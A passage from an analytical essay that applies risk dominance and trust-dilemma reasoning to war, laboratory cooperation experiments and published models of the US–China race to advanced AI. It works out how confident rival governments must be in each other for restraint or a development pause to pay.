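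*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) considers greater uncertainty, in which neither leader knows how much the other dislikes aggression. Each leader chooses once between a hawkish and a dovish action. Acting hawkishly lowers a leader's payoff by c, which only that leader knows. A hawk who meets a dove gains μ, which represents greed, and the dove loses d, which represents fear.

Suppose μ is 1, d is 10, and each leader's c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. Leaders with c below 1, an eighth of them, act hawkishly whatever they expect. The risk of meeting one makes leaders with c up to about 2.1 act hawkishly too. That raises the risk for everyone else, and as the process repeats, the limit rises to 3.4, 4.8, 6.4 and then past 8. Every leader then acts hawkishly, although seven in eight would have chosen peace if they were sure their rival would.

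Peace is harder to achieve here than risk dominance alone would imply. If two leaders each had a c of 7 and both knew it, each would need to be only one-third confident that the other would act peacefully, and peace would be risk dominant. In the example, both act hawkishly because neither knows what kind of leader the other is. Doubt about a rival's motives can therefore prevent peace even when the actual payoffs favour it.

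If costs range up to 12 instead, some leaders dislike aggression enough to remain dovish whatever they expect the other side to do, and they stop the spread of fear. One leader in twelve is hawkish by preference, but fear raises the share who act hawkishly to one in three. This is the kind of multiplier Schelling was looking for, and it requires no false alarms.

Some conflicts have causes other than fear. In Baliga and Sjöström's 2019 model, two countries can claim disputed territory, and a country that faces a claim can give way or fight. When war is very costly, a country that expects its rival to make a claim often does better to make none, as in the game of Chicken. Countries then make claims because they expect the other side to back down. A higher cost of war can even increase conflict, because it encourages each side to demand more. Risk dominance of peace is the wrong test for such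 a rivalry, because peace and mutual aggression are not its two equilibria.

### What the models leave out

Chassang and Padro i Miquel deliberately leave out several familiar causes of war. The two groups in their model do not bargain, so neither can offer a concession to avoid a fight, and they cannot renegotiate once a fight begins. Weapon stocks are fixed, although in practice a government that feared attack would probably buy more.

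Each group also acts as a single person, with no leader whose interests differ from the group's. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model, developed with Lucca, in which leaders need public support to stay in power. Leaders of full democracies are more inclined towards peace when the rival is peaceful, but they respond more aggressively than dictators to a growing threat, because frightened citizens replace leaders who seem weak. A leader can therefore have a stronger or weaker incentive for peace than the country does.

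In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, the payoffs from war are also the same in every period. A group that keeps the peace in one period can attack in the next on the same terms, so it never has to worry about missing its last good opportunity.

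## How an approaching decisive threshold changes the condition

A government that believes in a decisive threshold thinks that the first side to reach some level of capability will be able to dominate the other, and that this point is getting closer. Unlike the groups in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, it may therefore fear missing its last good opportunity to act. Whether or not the belief is correct, it affects all three numbers that determine how much confidence restraint requires.

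As a decisive threshold approaches, the temptation gain, g, rises because abandoning mutual restraint might win the whole contest as well as one round's advantage. The sucker's loss, ℓ, rises because a government that holds back while its rival advances may never catch up. The continuation probability, δ, falls because a dominated government cannot punish a defection, so fewer rounds remain in which punishment is possible.

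Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) quotes a similar argument that Stephen Van Evera made in 1985 about the outbreak of war in 1914. Many Europeans expected that war or a shift in the balance of power would soon settle who controlled Europe, so they saw little future benefit in preserving cooperation. Van Evera also thought that worries about the more distant future mattered, which complicates the argument.

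Higher stakes alone do not change the condition. The first mover's gain (g) and the victim's loss (ℓ) are both divided by the gain from mutual restraint over mutual defection, so doubling every payoff leaves them unchanged. They rise only if the threshold increases the first mover's gain and the victim's loss proportionally more than the gain from mutual restraint.

### A calculation in three stages

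The values of g, ℓ and δ in this table are invented to illustrate the argument. Nobody has estimated them for real governments.

| Stage | g | ℓ | δ | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold distant | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 11% |
| Threshold approaching | 1 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 39% |
| Threshold close | 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 80% |

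In the last row, two governments that both hold back each expect 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Defecting on a restrained rival earns 1 + 2 = 3, so holding back gains 2 if the rival also holds back, but loses 8 if the rival defects. The required confidence is therefore 8/(8 + 2), or 80%.

Restraint is an equilibrium at every stage because δ is always above the equilibrium threshold. But restraint stops being risk-dominant before the last stage. If all three numbers change steadily, this happens about a fifth of the way from the second stage to the third.

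The laboratory results suggest that cooperation would start to break down earlier, because only the first of the three stages requires as little confidence in the other side as the games in which cooperation rates were high.

Most of the increase in required confidence comes from the fear of being overtaken (ℓ). Starting from the first stage, raising g alone to its final value increases it only from 11% to 12.5%. Lowering δ alone increases it to 22%, and raising ℓ alone to 48%. Starting from the last stage, returning ℓ to 1 reduces the required confidence from 80% to 33%, while returning g or δ to its original value leaves it above 50%. These comparisons depend on the invented numbers, in which ℓ rises eightfold and g only fourfold.

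The table also makes restraint look easier than it would be for governments that anticipate the later stages, because it treats each stage as if it would last. Expecting a later breakdown can make restraint break down sooner. Suppose there is a 20% chance of moving to the next stage after each round, and both governments expect restraint to collapse in the third stage. In the second stage, cooperation then continues with probability 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the required confidence rises from 39% to 73%. If they therefore expect restraint to collapse in the second stage too, the required confidence in the first stage rises from 11% to 33%.

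A belief that the race itself is dangerous has the opposite effect and lowers the confidence that restraint requires. Suppose mutual restraint in the last stage gains each government 10 points, which makes the temptation gain 20 points and the sucker's loss 80. If both governments come to believe that a race would be 20 points worse than they had thought, the gain from mutual restraint rises to 30 points and the sucker's loss falls to 60. Then g falls to 0.67 and ℓ to 2, and the required confidence drops from 80% to 37.5%. An approaching threshold therefore undermines restraint most when governments fear losing the race much more than the race itself.

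### Guessing where the threshold is

If both governments knew exactly when one of them would cross the threshold, and that punishment would be impossible afterwards, restraint would unravel backwards from that date, as cooperation does in theory when players know which round is the last.

An uncertain date avoids this problem. Suppose the two governments would otherwise expect another round with probability 0.9, but think there is a one-in-nine chance after each round that one of them will cross the threshold. The chance of another round in which punishment is possible is then 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, as in the last row of the table. Restraint can still be an equilibrium, because there is always some chance that the rival will be able to respond.

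Uncertainty about the distance to the threshold also affects the payoffs. If a government thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it is in the last stage and a three-in-four chance that it is still in the first, averaging its gains and losses over the two possibilities gives a required confidence of 29%. The required confidence passes 50% once the government puts the chance of being in the last stage above about 56%.

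The government must also guess what its rival thinks. Suppose it believes there is a 75% chance that its rival is alarmed, and it expects an alarmed rival to race and a calm one to hold back. It then sees only a 25% chance that the rival will hold back, less than the 29% it needs, so it races even though it thinks the threshold is probably distant. The rival may be equally calm and make the same mistake. Each would then see the other racing and conclude that its fears were justified.

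Doubt about how far ahead the rival is adds to the problem. A government that sees a surge of activity may not know whether the rival is about to win or trying to catch up. Even good intelligence about the rival's progress would leave it unsure how the rival judged its own position. As in global-games models of surprise attack, small differences between private estimates can matter a great deal when the required confidence is near one half.

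Uncertainty can also favour restraint. In an arms-race experiment, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) found that deterrence was stronger when players could not see each other's weapons stocks. One plausible explanation is that a player who can't tell whether the other is weak has to allow for retaliation. This effect would be much weaker if both sides believed that crossing the threshold would leave the loser unable to retaliate.

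### If no threshold is obvious

Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors have proposed that rival states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues against the proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saying that there is no obvious threshold at which to launch such an attack. He expects AI far more capable than people to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and often with years between a discovery and its practical use.

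If he is right, and both governments believe it, restraint becomes much easier. Suppose an advance comes in ten equal steps instead of one leap, and the rival can see and answer each step. A government that defects once in the last stage then gains 0.2 instead of 2, and its victim loses 0.8 instead of 8. With δ still at 0.8, the required confidence falls from 80% to 17%. The small steps help because a government that falls one step behind can still respond before it falls ten behind.

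Mazarr also argues that MAIM would be unstable because there is no obvious threshold. Each government would watch the other closely for a moment of danger that neither could identify, and could easily misread what it saw. He and two colleagues warned that this could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The two arguments are compatible because they apply to governments with different beliefs. Gradual progress reassures governments that do not believe in a sudden, decisive advantage. Governments that do believe in one have no shared signal that it is still safe to wait, because there is no visible line. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that a belief in quick, all-or-nothing advantages might tempt governments into destabilising actions. He reports that neither the United States nor China seems to hold this belief so far.

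He expects leaders to see that progress is uneven and to be calmed by it. This is the weakest step in his argument, because leaders would have to judge this from incomplete information about a rival's most secret projects. Leaders on both sides would also have to be reassured. With the first-stage payoffs, a calm government should hold back unless it is at least 89% sure that its rival will race, but with the second-stage payoffs, being 61% sure would be enough to make it race.

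### Cooperation before a known end

No experiment can reproduce a decisive threshold, but several include parts of the problem. Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data are of limited use here because δ stayed constant during each game, so no player saw it fall.

Games with a known last round more closely resemble an approaching threshold. In a meta-analysis and a new experiment, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel found that, with experience, subjects came to cooperate as long as the other player did, until some round near the end, and then to defect. Reasoning backward from the last round implies that they should instead defect from the start. Among pairs that had established cooperation, the first defection came earlier as subjects played more games, but the shift was slow.

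A known end therefore harms cooperation less in practice than in theory, at least at first. Cooperation mostly breaks down shortly before the end, and players learn to defect earlier only by playing the same game many times. Governments would approach a decisive threshold only once, so they might keep cooperating for longer than experienced subjects do. But the last round of a laboratory game is worth no more than the others, so a player who defects one round too late loses only a few points. A government might expect to lose everything if it waits too long, which gives it a stronger reason to defect early.

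The chance of another round matters separately from the number of rounds. Tingley describes an experiment in which Dal Bó compared games of fixed length with games that ended at random but had the same expected length. Dal Bó found that the benefit of repetition came from the chance that play would continue.

A sudden change in payoffs can also end cooperation quickly. In Duffy and Fehr's experiment, cooperation was almost universal in a stag hunt but became rare when the game changed to a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike two rival governments, however, the subjects kept changing partners.

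### When power or stakes change during play

In *War and Peace: How Economic Prospects Drive Conflictuality* (2025), Jiang, Villeval and colleagues studied permanent rivals whose relative power reversed. They put 296 students at Shandong University into fixed pairs for 21 periods. In each period, the two split a sum of money equally unless one of them challenged. A challenge destroyed a tenth of the money, cost the challenger another 1%, and divided the rest according to strength. The rising player's share of strength grew steadily from 20% to 80% as the established player's share shrank.

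A student who cared only about money would challenge in the eight periods when he was strongest. This implies conflict in 76% of periods, whether the sum at stake grows, shrinks or stays the same. In the experiment, its direction mattered:

| Sum at stake | Established player challenged, periods 1–8 | Rising player challenged, periods 14–21 | Periods with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 78% | 86% | 74% |
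| Constant | 68% | 90% | 68% |
| Growing | 55% | 75% | 58% |

Established players often held back while they were ahead, especially when they expected the sum to grow. Once the balance had reversed, the rising players challenged at least three quarters of the time in every version, so established players who feared this were usually right. But early peace tended to last. Pairs that avoided conflict in the first period had conflict in 38% of the remaining periods, compared with 78% for the other pairs. Some of that difference may be because some students were more peaceful to begin with.

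Established players at the start of the growing version had about the same strength and amount of money at stake as rising players at the end of the shrinking version. The established players challenged 55% of the time, while the rising players, who had little future left, challenged 86% of the time. In the reverse comparison, established players facing a shrinking sum challenged 78% of the time, and rising players at the end of the growing version challenged 75% of the time. A long future seems to have encouraged restraint only when the sum was growing.

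In the experiment, two players who kept the peace shared the growth equally. A government that believes in a decisive threshold expects the growth to go mainly to the winner, so the growing stakes of such a threshold would not necessarily have the same effect.

Shifting power can cause conflict even when nobody fears an attack. A government that expects to become weaker may start a preventive war to stop its rival from becoming stronger. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) separates this motive from the pre-emptive one by using a game in which only the declining player can start a fight.

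In each of the game's two stages, the rising player offered the declining player a share of ten tokens. If the declining player fought, the winner took all 20 tokens from both stages, and each player usually paid a cost of five. The declining player's chance of winning was 80% in the first stage and 30% in the second. Fighting early was therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. Even if the rising player offered everything in the first stage, the declining player would get only ten, because the rising player had no reason to offer anything in the second. The other versions changed one feature at a time:

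| Version | Average payoff from fighting early | Declining players who fought early |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 11 | 57% |
| Smaller shift in power | 9 | 41% |
| Binding promise about the second stage | 11 | 44% |
| Free messages beforehand | 11 | 29% |
| Same partner for 20 games | 11 | 37% |
| Higher cost of fighting | 7 | 27% |
| Lower cost of fighting | 15 | 72% |

The differences go in the expected direction but are smaller than the theory implies. Under the theory, every declining player should have fought early in the basic game, and none should have needed to when the shift was smaller. Some players may have preferred a guaranteed ten tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average, or accepted ten because it was an equal split of the total.

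After power had shifted in the basic game, rising players offered an average of only 0.47 tokens out of ten. Unenforceable promises about the second stage had no measurable effect on whether the declining player fought, which was reasonable given how little rising players then offered. In a race towards a decisive threshold, rivals would have the same reason to doubt a leading government's promise to be generous after it has won.

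### When a longer future makes conflict worse

A higher δ makes restraint easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it can make restraint harder when power is about to shift. In Tingley's experiment, one player proposed how to divide a resource in each period, and the other accepted or fought for permanent control of it. The proposer's chance of winning a fight was 30% in the first period and 70% from the second on. If they fought, each player lost a fifth of one period's resource.

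Responders had more reason to fight in the first period when δ was higher, because they were more likely to reach a future in which they would be weaker. Among subjects who had already played one full set of games, responders rejected 51% of first-period offers when δ was 0.3 and 63% when it was 0.7. This difference is only weakly significant, but it was clearer among offers of at least half the resource, where the rates were 45% and 61%.

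McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, found a similar effect without a prior shift in power. Their 72 subjects at UCLA chose once per game between splitting a prize and fighting for it. A split gave each player 20 points in every round. If they fought, the winner received 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later round, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and received nothing after that.

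When the game lasted only one round (δ = 0), a split was worth 20 points and a fight five on average. The totals rose to 40 for a split and 55 for a fight when δ was 1/2, and to 80 and 155 when it was 3/4. Subjects chose to fight significantly more often at both higher values of δ than at zero, but the overall difference between 1/2 and 3/4 was not significant.

These results are consistent with the ones from the prisoner's dilemma. More rounds discourage defection there because a defector gives up later cooperation, but they make fighting more attractive when the winner gains permanent control and benefits from it in every later round.

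An approaching threshold might leave few rounds in which a rival can punish a defection, followed by a long period in which the winner keeps its advantage. Only the shortage of rounds belongs in δ. The lasting advantage increases g for the winner and ℓ for the loser. If the advantage is worth just 0.1 in each later round, a tenth of the gain from mutual restraint, and has a 95% chance of lasting from each round to the next, it adds 0.1 × 0.95/0.05 = 1.9 to g. Caring more about the distant future would therefore make a government more willing to hold back if it expected its rival to remain able to punish a defection, but more eager to move first if it expected the winner's advantage to last.

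## Risk dominance in models of the race to advanced AI

Debates about whether rival governments could hold back from advanced AI usually concern whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does, or a trust dilemma. The answer determines whether restraint is an equilibrium, but not how sure each government must be that the other will hold back for restraint to be worthwhile. Few published models include that calculation, although most contain the payoffs needed for it.

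### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that arms control for superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would be very unstable. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that a government a few months behind might stay behind permanently. He pointed to the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others would do so. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's terms, the first motive is predatory and the second is pre-emptive. Only the predatory motive makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, because fear of a rival can also start a race in a trust dilemma.

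Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then dispute it. They argue that its supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They also warn readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs in their tables, not the numbers. The order is enough to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma, but risk dominance also depends on how far apart the payoffs are. Two people can therefore agree that the race is a trust dilemma and still disagree about whether restraint is a reasonable choice.

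In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as the case for racing does, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. But a system that could defeat a nuclear power would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, and the few people in charge of the finished system could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would prefer not to build superintelligence if it believed its rival would not build it either.

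Their illustration gives each state a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their description of the game.) They say that a state should defect if the chance that the other will cooperate falls below "some critical level", but they do not calculate that level. With these payoffs, it is 1/9, or about 11%.

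They also say that this level falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens, which they see as a reason for optimism. That is true only if the sucker's payoff stays the same. If a lone cooperator got −100 instead of 0, the gap would still be 9 points, but the required confidence would be 101/109, or 93%. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive military advantage has good reason to put a very low value on being the only one to hold back.

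Another example in the same paper gives a similar figure. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show why a state concerned with survival might risk human extinction. The example also implies, although they do not say so, that the United States would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would. This is still a trust dilemma, because the United States would not take the 10% risk if it were certain that China would hold back.

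The LessWrong post replies mainly to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that superintelligence is unlike nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act, so a government that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. In his view, deterrence would work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%. In the post's model, nothing changes if neither side builds. If one side builds, it either wins at the other's expense or loses control of its AI, which is doom for both. If both build, each is equally likely to get there first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is below a certain threshold and a trust dilemma when it is above. The threshold is Ash's 50% only if doom is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

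*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for the policy research organisation RAND, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (made possible by AI breakthroughs), repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes competition worse. Repeated play can worsen competition when winning brings a lasting advantage, as in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment. In Root's last version, risks such as misuse and loss of control accumulate over time, which could make cooperation possible.

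Root and the LessWrong post start from opposite descriptions of the race, but in both, a large enough shared risk can make restraint possible. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how large that risk is.

### The shared cost that makes restraint risk dominant

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, give the simplest model for calculating how large that risk must be. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The country that develops AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B.

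If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. These values are not from the RAND report, which keeps the model in symbols. A country's expected payoffs are then:

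| A country's own choice | The other chooses baseline | The other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 44 − c |
| Accelerated | 76 − c | 60 − c |

Accelerating raises a country's expected share of the prize by 16 points whatever the other does. In general, this gain, d, is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Accelerating also adds a loss c from the risk of catastrophe, but only if the other country is holding back, because if the other is already accelerating, both countries face that risk anyway.

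Abraham and colleagues show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma when d is greater than c. When c is greater than d, restraint and acceleration are both equilibria. They write that "mutual baseline development is as stable as mutual acceleration", but the two equilibria are not equally robust to doubt about what the rival will do.

The RAND report does not include a test of risk dominance, but its payoffs are enough for one. Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. Accelerating gains d for certain and costs c with probability p, so holding back pays when

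pc ≥ d, or p ≥ d/c.

The required confidence is therefore d/c. Restraint is risk dominant only when this is below one half, which means c must be greater than 2d. In the example, restraint is an equilibrium once the shared cost passes 16 and risk dominant once it passes 32.

| Shared cost c | Is restraint an equilibrium? | Is it risk dominant? | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | No | Restraint never pays |
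| 20 | Yes | No | 80% |
| 40 | Yes | Yes | 40% |
| 80 | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| 160 | Yes | Yes | 10% |

With the shared cost c at 20, a country that abandons mutual restraint loses 4 points and one that abandons mutual acceleration loses 16, so mutual acceleration is much more stable. In the pooled laboratory data, cooperation reached 70% only in games that required less than 14% confidence that the other player would cooperate. Meeting that condition in this model would take a shared cost of more than 114, which exceeds the whole value of being first.

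Private estimates of the danger lead to the same dividing line. Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that both countries have the same view of the risks. If each country instead has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of c, doubt about the rival's estimate raises the cut-off for holding back, as in the model of surprise attack, here from 16 to 32. Above 32, restraint can survive, but so can mutual acceleration, because no value of c makes restraint the best reply to a rival that is certain to accelerate.

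That last result assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues mention changing this assumption in future work. If c is 20 and a second accelerator adds another 10 points of harm, the required confidence falls from 80% to 60%. If it adds more than 16, holding back is the better choice even against a rival that is racing. It therefore matters for this model whether a second reckless project makes a catastrophe much more likely.

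### When AGI could arrive in any round

In a repeated version of the RAND model, the countries choose a pace in every round until AGI arrives. The chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round is constant, so it plays the same role as δ in the laboratory games. Before AGI arrives, the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI.

If each country had to commit to one pace for the whole race, and the interim returns were the same whatever they chose, restraint would again be an equilibrium only when c exceeded d. Restraint is easier when countries can respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider Grim, with acceleration as the defection. A country that accelerates first has a head start for only one round before its rival catches up. The head start helps only if AGI arrives in that round, so its expected value is (1 − δ)d. The loss from the race that follows is still c,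 because AGI will eventually arrive while both are accelerating.

Setting the interim returns to zero gives a simple test, which again is not in the RAND report. Grim is an equilibrium when c is at least (1 − δ)d, and the required confidence is

(1 − δ)d/c.

With d at 16, the required confidence is:

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | c = 10 | c = 20 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 8% | 4% |
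| 25% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | Restraint never pays | 72% | 36% |

With c at 10, the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, but in the repeated game a government needs little confidence in its rival to choose restraint when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. As AGI's arrival becomes more likely, the required confidence rises towards d/c, the level required in the one-round game. With c at 10, restraint stops being risk dominant when the chance of arrival passes 31% a round, and stops being an equilibrium at 62.5%. A government that thinks AGI is near therefore needs more confidence in its rival than one that thinks AGI is far away, even if they agree about every payoff.

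The table rests on two assumptions that favour restraint. One is that a country notices its rival accelerating after a single round. A round is as long as it takes to detect the change and respond, so if a country could hide its project for years, rounds would be longer and AGI would be much more likely to arrive in each one. The other is that accelerating changes who is likely to win but not when AGI arrives. If accelerating alone raised the chance of arrival in that round from 10% to 30%, the required confidence with c at 20 would be 24% instead of 8%.

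Interim returns can matter even more. Abraham and colleagues show that if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, restraint is possible if two countries at the baseline pace earn more before it arrives than two that accelerate. That condition is demanding because faster development might well bring in more money before AGI arrives. Suppose a country earns 1 point in each round it accelerates and nothing in each round it holds back. With a 10% chance of arrival per round, restraint is then an equilibrium only if c exceeds 10.6. With a 2% chance, c must exceed about 49, because holding back means giving up those earnings for much longer.

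### The chance of doom at which a pause is risk dominant

The LessWrong post shows when a pause becomes an equilibrium but does not test whether it is risk-dominant. To apply that test, let q be the chance of doom. Winning is worth 1, losing −1, doom −9 and a mutual pause 0.

A government that builds while its rival pauses expects (1 − q) − 9q, which is below zero when q is above 10%, matching the post. If both build, each expects −9q, since the chances of winning and losing cancel out. A government that pauses while its rival builds expects −(1 − q) − 9q. Compared with building, pausing therefore gains 9q − (1 − q) if the rival pauses but loses 1 − q if the rival builds. The gain is larger than the loss only when 9q is more than 2(1 − q), which requires q to be above 2/11, or about 18%.

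When the chance of doom is between 10% and 18%, the post is right that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, but a government that thinks its rival is equally likely to build or pause should still build. To justify pausing, the government's confidence that its rival will pause must be at least (1 − q)/(9q), where q is the chance of doom. This is 63% when q is 15%. According to the post, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have given probabilities of at least 10%. At exactly 10%, a government with these payoffs would need to be certain that its rival would pause.

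The post's author responds to Ash's worry about losing by noting that the value of losing does not affect when the trust dilemma begins, for the same reason that the sucker's loss does not appear in the equilibrium condition. The value of losing does affect the required confidence, as the last column shows.

| Chance of doom | Required confidence, losing worth −1 | Required confidence, losing worth −5 |
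|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% | 84% |
| 20% | 44% | 71% |
| 30% | 26% | 51% |
| 40% | 17% | 38% |

If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, a pause is still an equilibrium once the chance of doom reaches 10%, but it is not risk dominant until that chance reaches about 31%. Ash was wrong that fear of losing rules out a stable pause, but that fear could still be a good reason not to trust one. The author says the hard part would be verification and assurance, and these figures give some idea of how much assurance a pause would need.

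### If the rival is certain to race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether rivals race. In the model, a government chooses between deploying AGI first and letting its rival do so. If the AGI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals harmful to people, both governments suffer no matter which one deployed it. The loss from a catastrophe is therefore part of the payoff from either choice, and it cancels out when the government compares the two.

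In an invented example, deployment costs 10, the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe costs each side 100. A safe AGI is worth V to the first mover and nothing to the second. Deploying first is then worth 0.5V − 50 − 10, and following is worth −50. Deploying first is better than following when V is above 20, but its expected value is positive only when V is above 120. If the cost of catastrophe doubles, the first threshold stays at 20 and the second rises to 220. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where governments deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

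The shared harm from a catastrophe cancels out only when the rival is certain to deploy. Tan says that he is modelling a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues model the choice before it starts. In their model, too, the shared harm has no effect on a government that is sure its rival will accelerate, but it matters if the rival might hold back. In the example, suppose that V is 60 and that a government which waits has some chance of avoiding deployment altogether. Waiting is the better choice if that chance is at least 40%, or at least 20% if the harm from the catastrophe is 200. A greater danger can therefore still discourage a race, but only among governments that think their rivals might hold back.

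Tan also considers a government that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. The loss from a catastrophe then no longer cancels out, and the prospect of that loss makes the government keener to deploy. If it gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 40%, deploying first avoids an expected loss of 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment in the example, so the government would deploy even if a safe AGI were worth almost nothing. Concern about the danger encourages restraint only if each side thinks the danger is about as great whoever wins.

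### A pause between unequal rivals

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a temporary pause that gives priority to safety. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of C. In the harshest case, the loser gets nothing. A country that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing is safe. Racing against a country that has paused makes winning more likely but not certain.

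They describe four "worlds". Both countries pause when C is very high, and both race when it is low. In between, either the countries face a trust dilemma or the leader pauses while the laggard races. They do not test for risk dominance, but it can be calculated from their formulas. For two equally capable countries with little uncertainty about the technology, a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium when C reaches about 1.6 and becomes risk dominant at about 2.9. From about 8.9, pausing is best even against a rival that races, because a country that pauses might still win, and would then win safely. These values of C are not comparable with the costs in the LessWrong post, where a mutual pause means that nobody builds superintelligence.

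A lead raises the equilibrium threshold much more than the risk-dominance threshold. Suppose one country would have a 73% chance of winning if both chose the same policy. A pause is then an equilibrium only when C reaches 2.8, because the laggard has more to gain by racing. The risk-dominance threshold rises only slightly, to 3.0, because the leader loses less by pausing alone, which offsets most of the laggard's added temptation to race. Chassang and Padro i Miquel found a similar effect between unequal military rivals.

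Roussel and colleagues expect racing to be most likely when the countries are nearly level. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes a related problem with revealing how capable each side is. In its model, rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut more corners on safety if they discover that they are close. Races in which a small lead makes a big difference to the chance of winning are generally at least as dangerous as races in which it matters less, and often more so.

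### Safety in a population of developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses risk dominance to predict which behaviour will spread among AI developers. In its model, pairs of developers race through a number of steps towards a large prize. Some always take safety precautions, which take money and time. Others never do, and they move s times as fast. An unsafe developer has a probability r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

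When the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, only the prize matters. Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. If each of two safe developers earns 1 per unit of time, the payoffs are approximately:

| A developer's own behaviour | The other is safe | The other is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 3(1 − r) | 1.5(1 − r) |

An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize instead of half, in two thirds of the time, so its payoff before allowing for disaster is 3. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when r is above 1 − 1/s, or about 33%. Safety is risk dominant only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%. Between these two values of r, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe development spreads. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone.

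The zone contains two different games, which the paper does not separate. Safety is an equilibrium when 1 ≥ 3(1 − r), which requires the risk r to be at least 67%. From 33% to 67%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. From 67% to 78%, it is a trust dilemma in which safety is not risk dominant. At a risk of 75%, for example, a developer should take precautions only if it is at least 60% sure that its rival will.

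In Han and colleagues' model, 100 developers copy one another rather than reason about their rivals. A developer sometimes compares its earnings with another's, and the more the second has earned, the more likely the first is to copy its behaviour. New behaviours appear so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears. Han and colleagues call safety risk dominant if safe behaviour is more likely to spread from one developer to an entire unsafe population than unsafe behaviour is to spread from one developer to an entire safe population. A behaviour that takes over must pass through every possible mixture of the two types, so over the whole process a developer is about as likely to meet one type as the other. Without requiring developers to hold any beliefs about their rivals, this produces the same test as if each thought its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

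Copying is a more natural assumption for companies that compete in many markets than for two governments in a single race. The risk in the main model is also personal, so a safe developer loses nothing when an unsafe one has a disaster, whereas the RAND model has a shared cost. Han and colleagues report, however, that sharing the risk does not move the boundaries when the prize is near. Adding competitors does move them, and the dilemma zone grows because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins.

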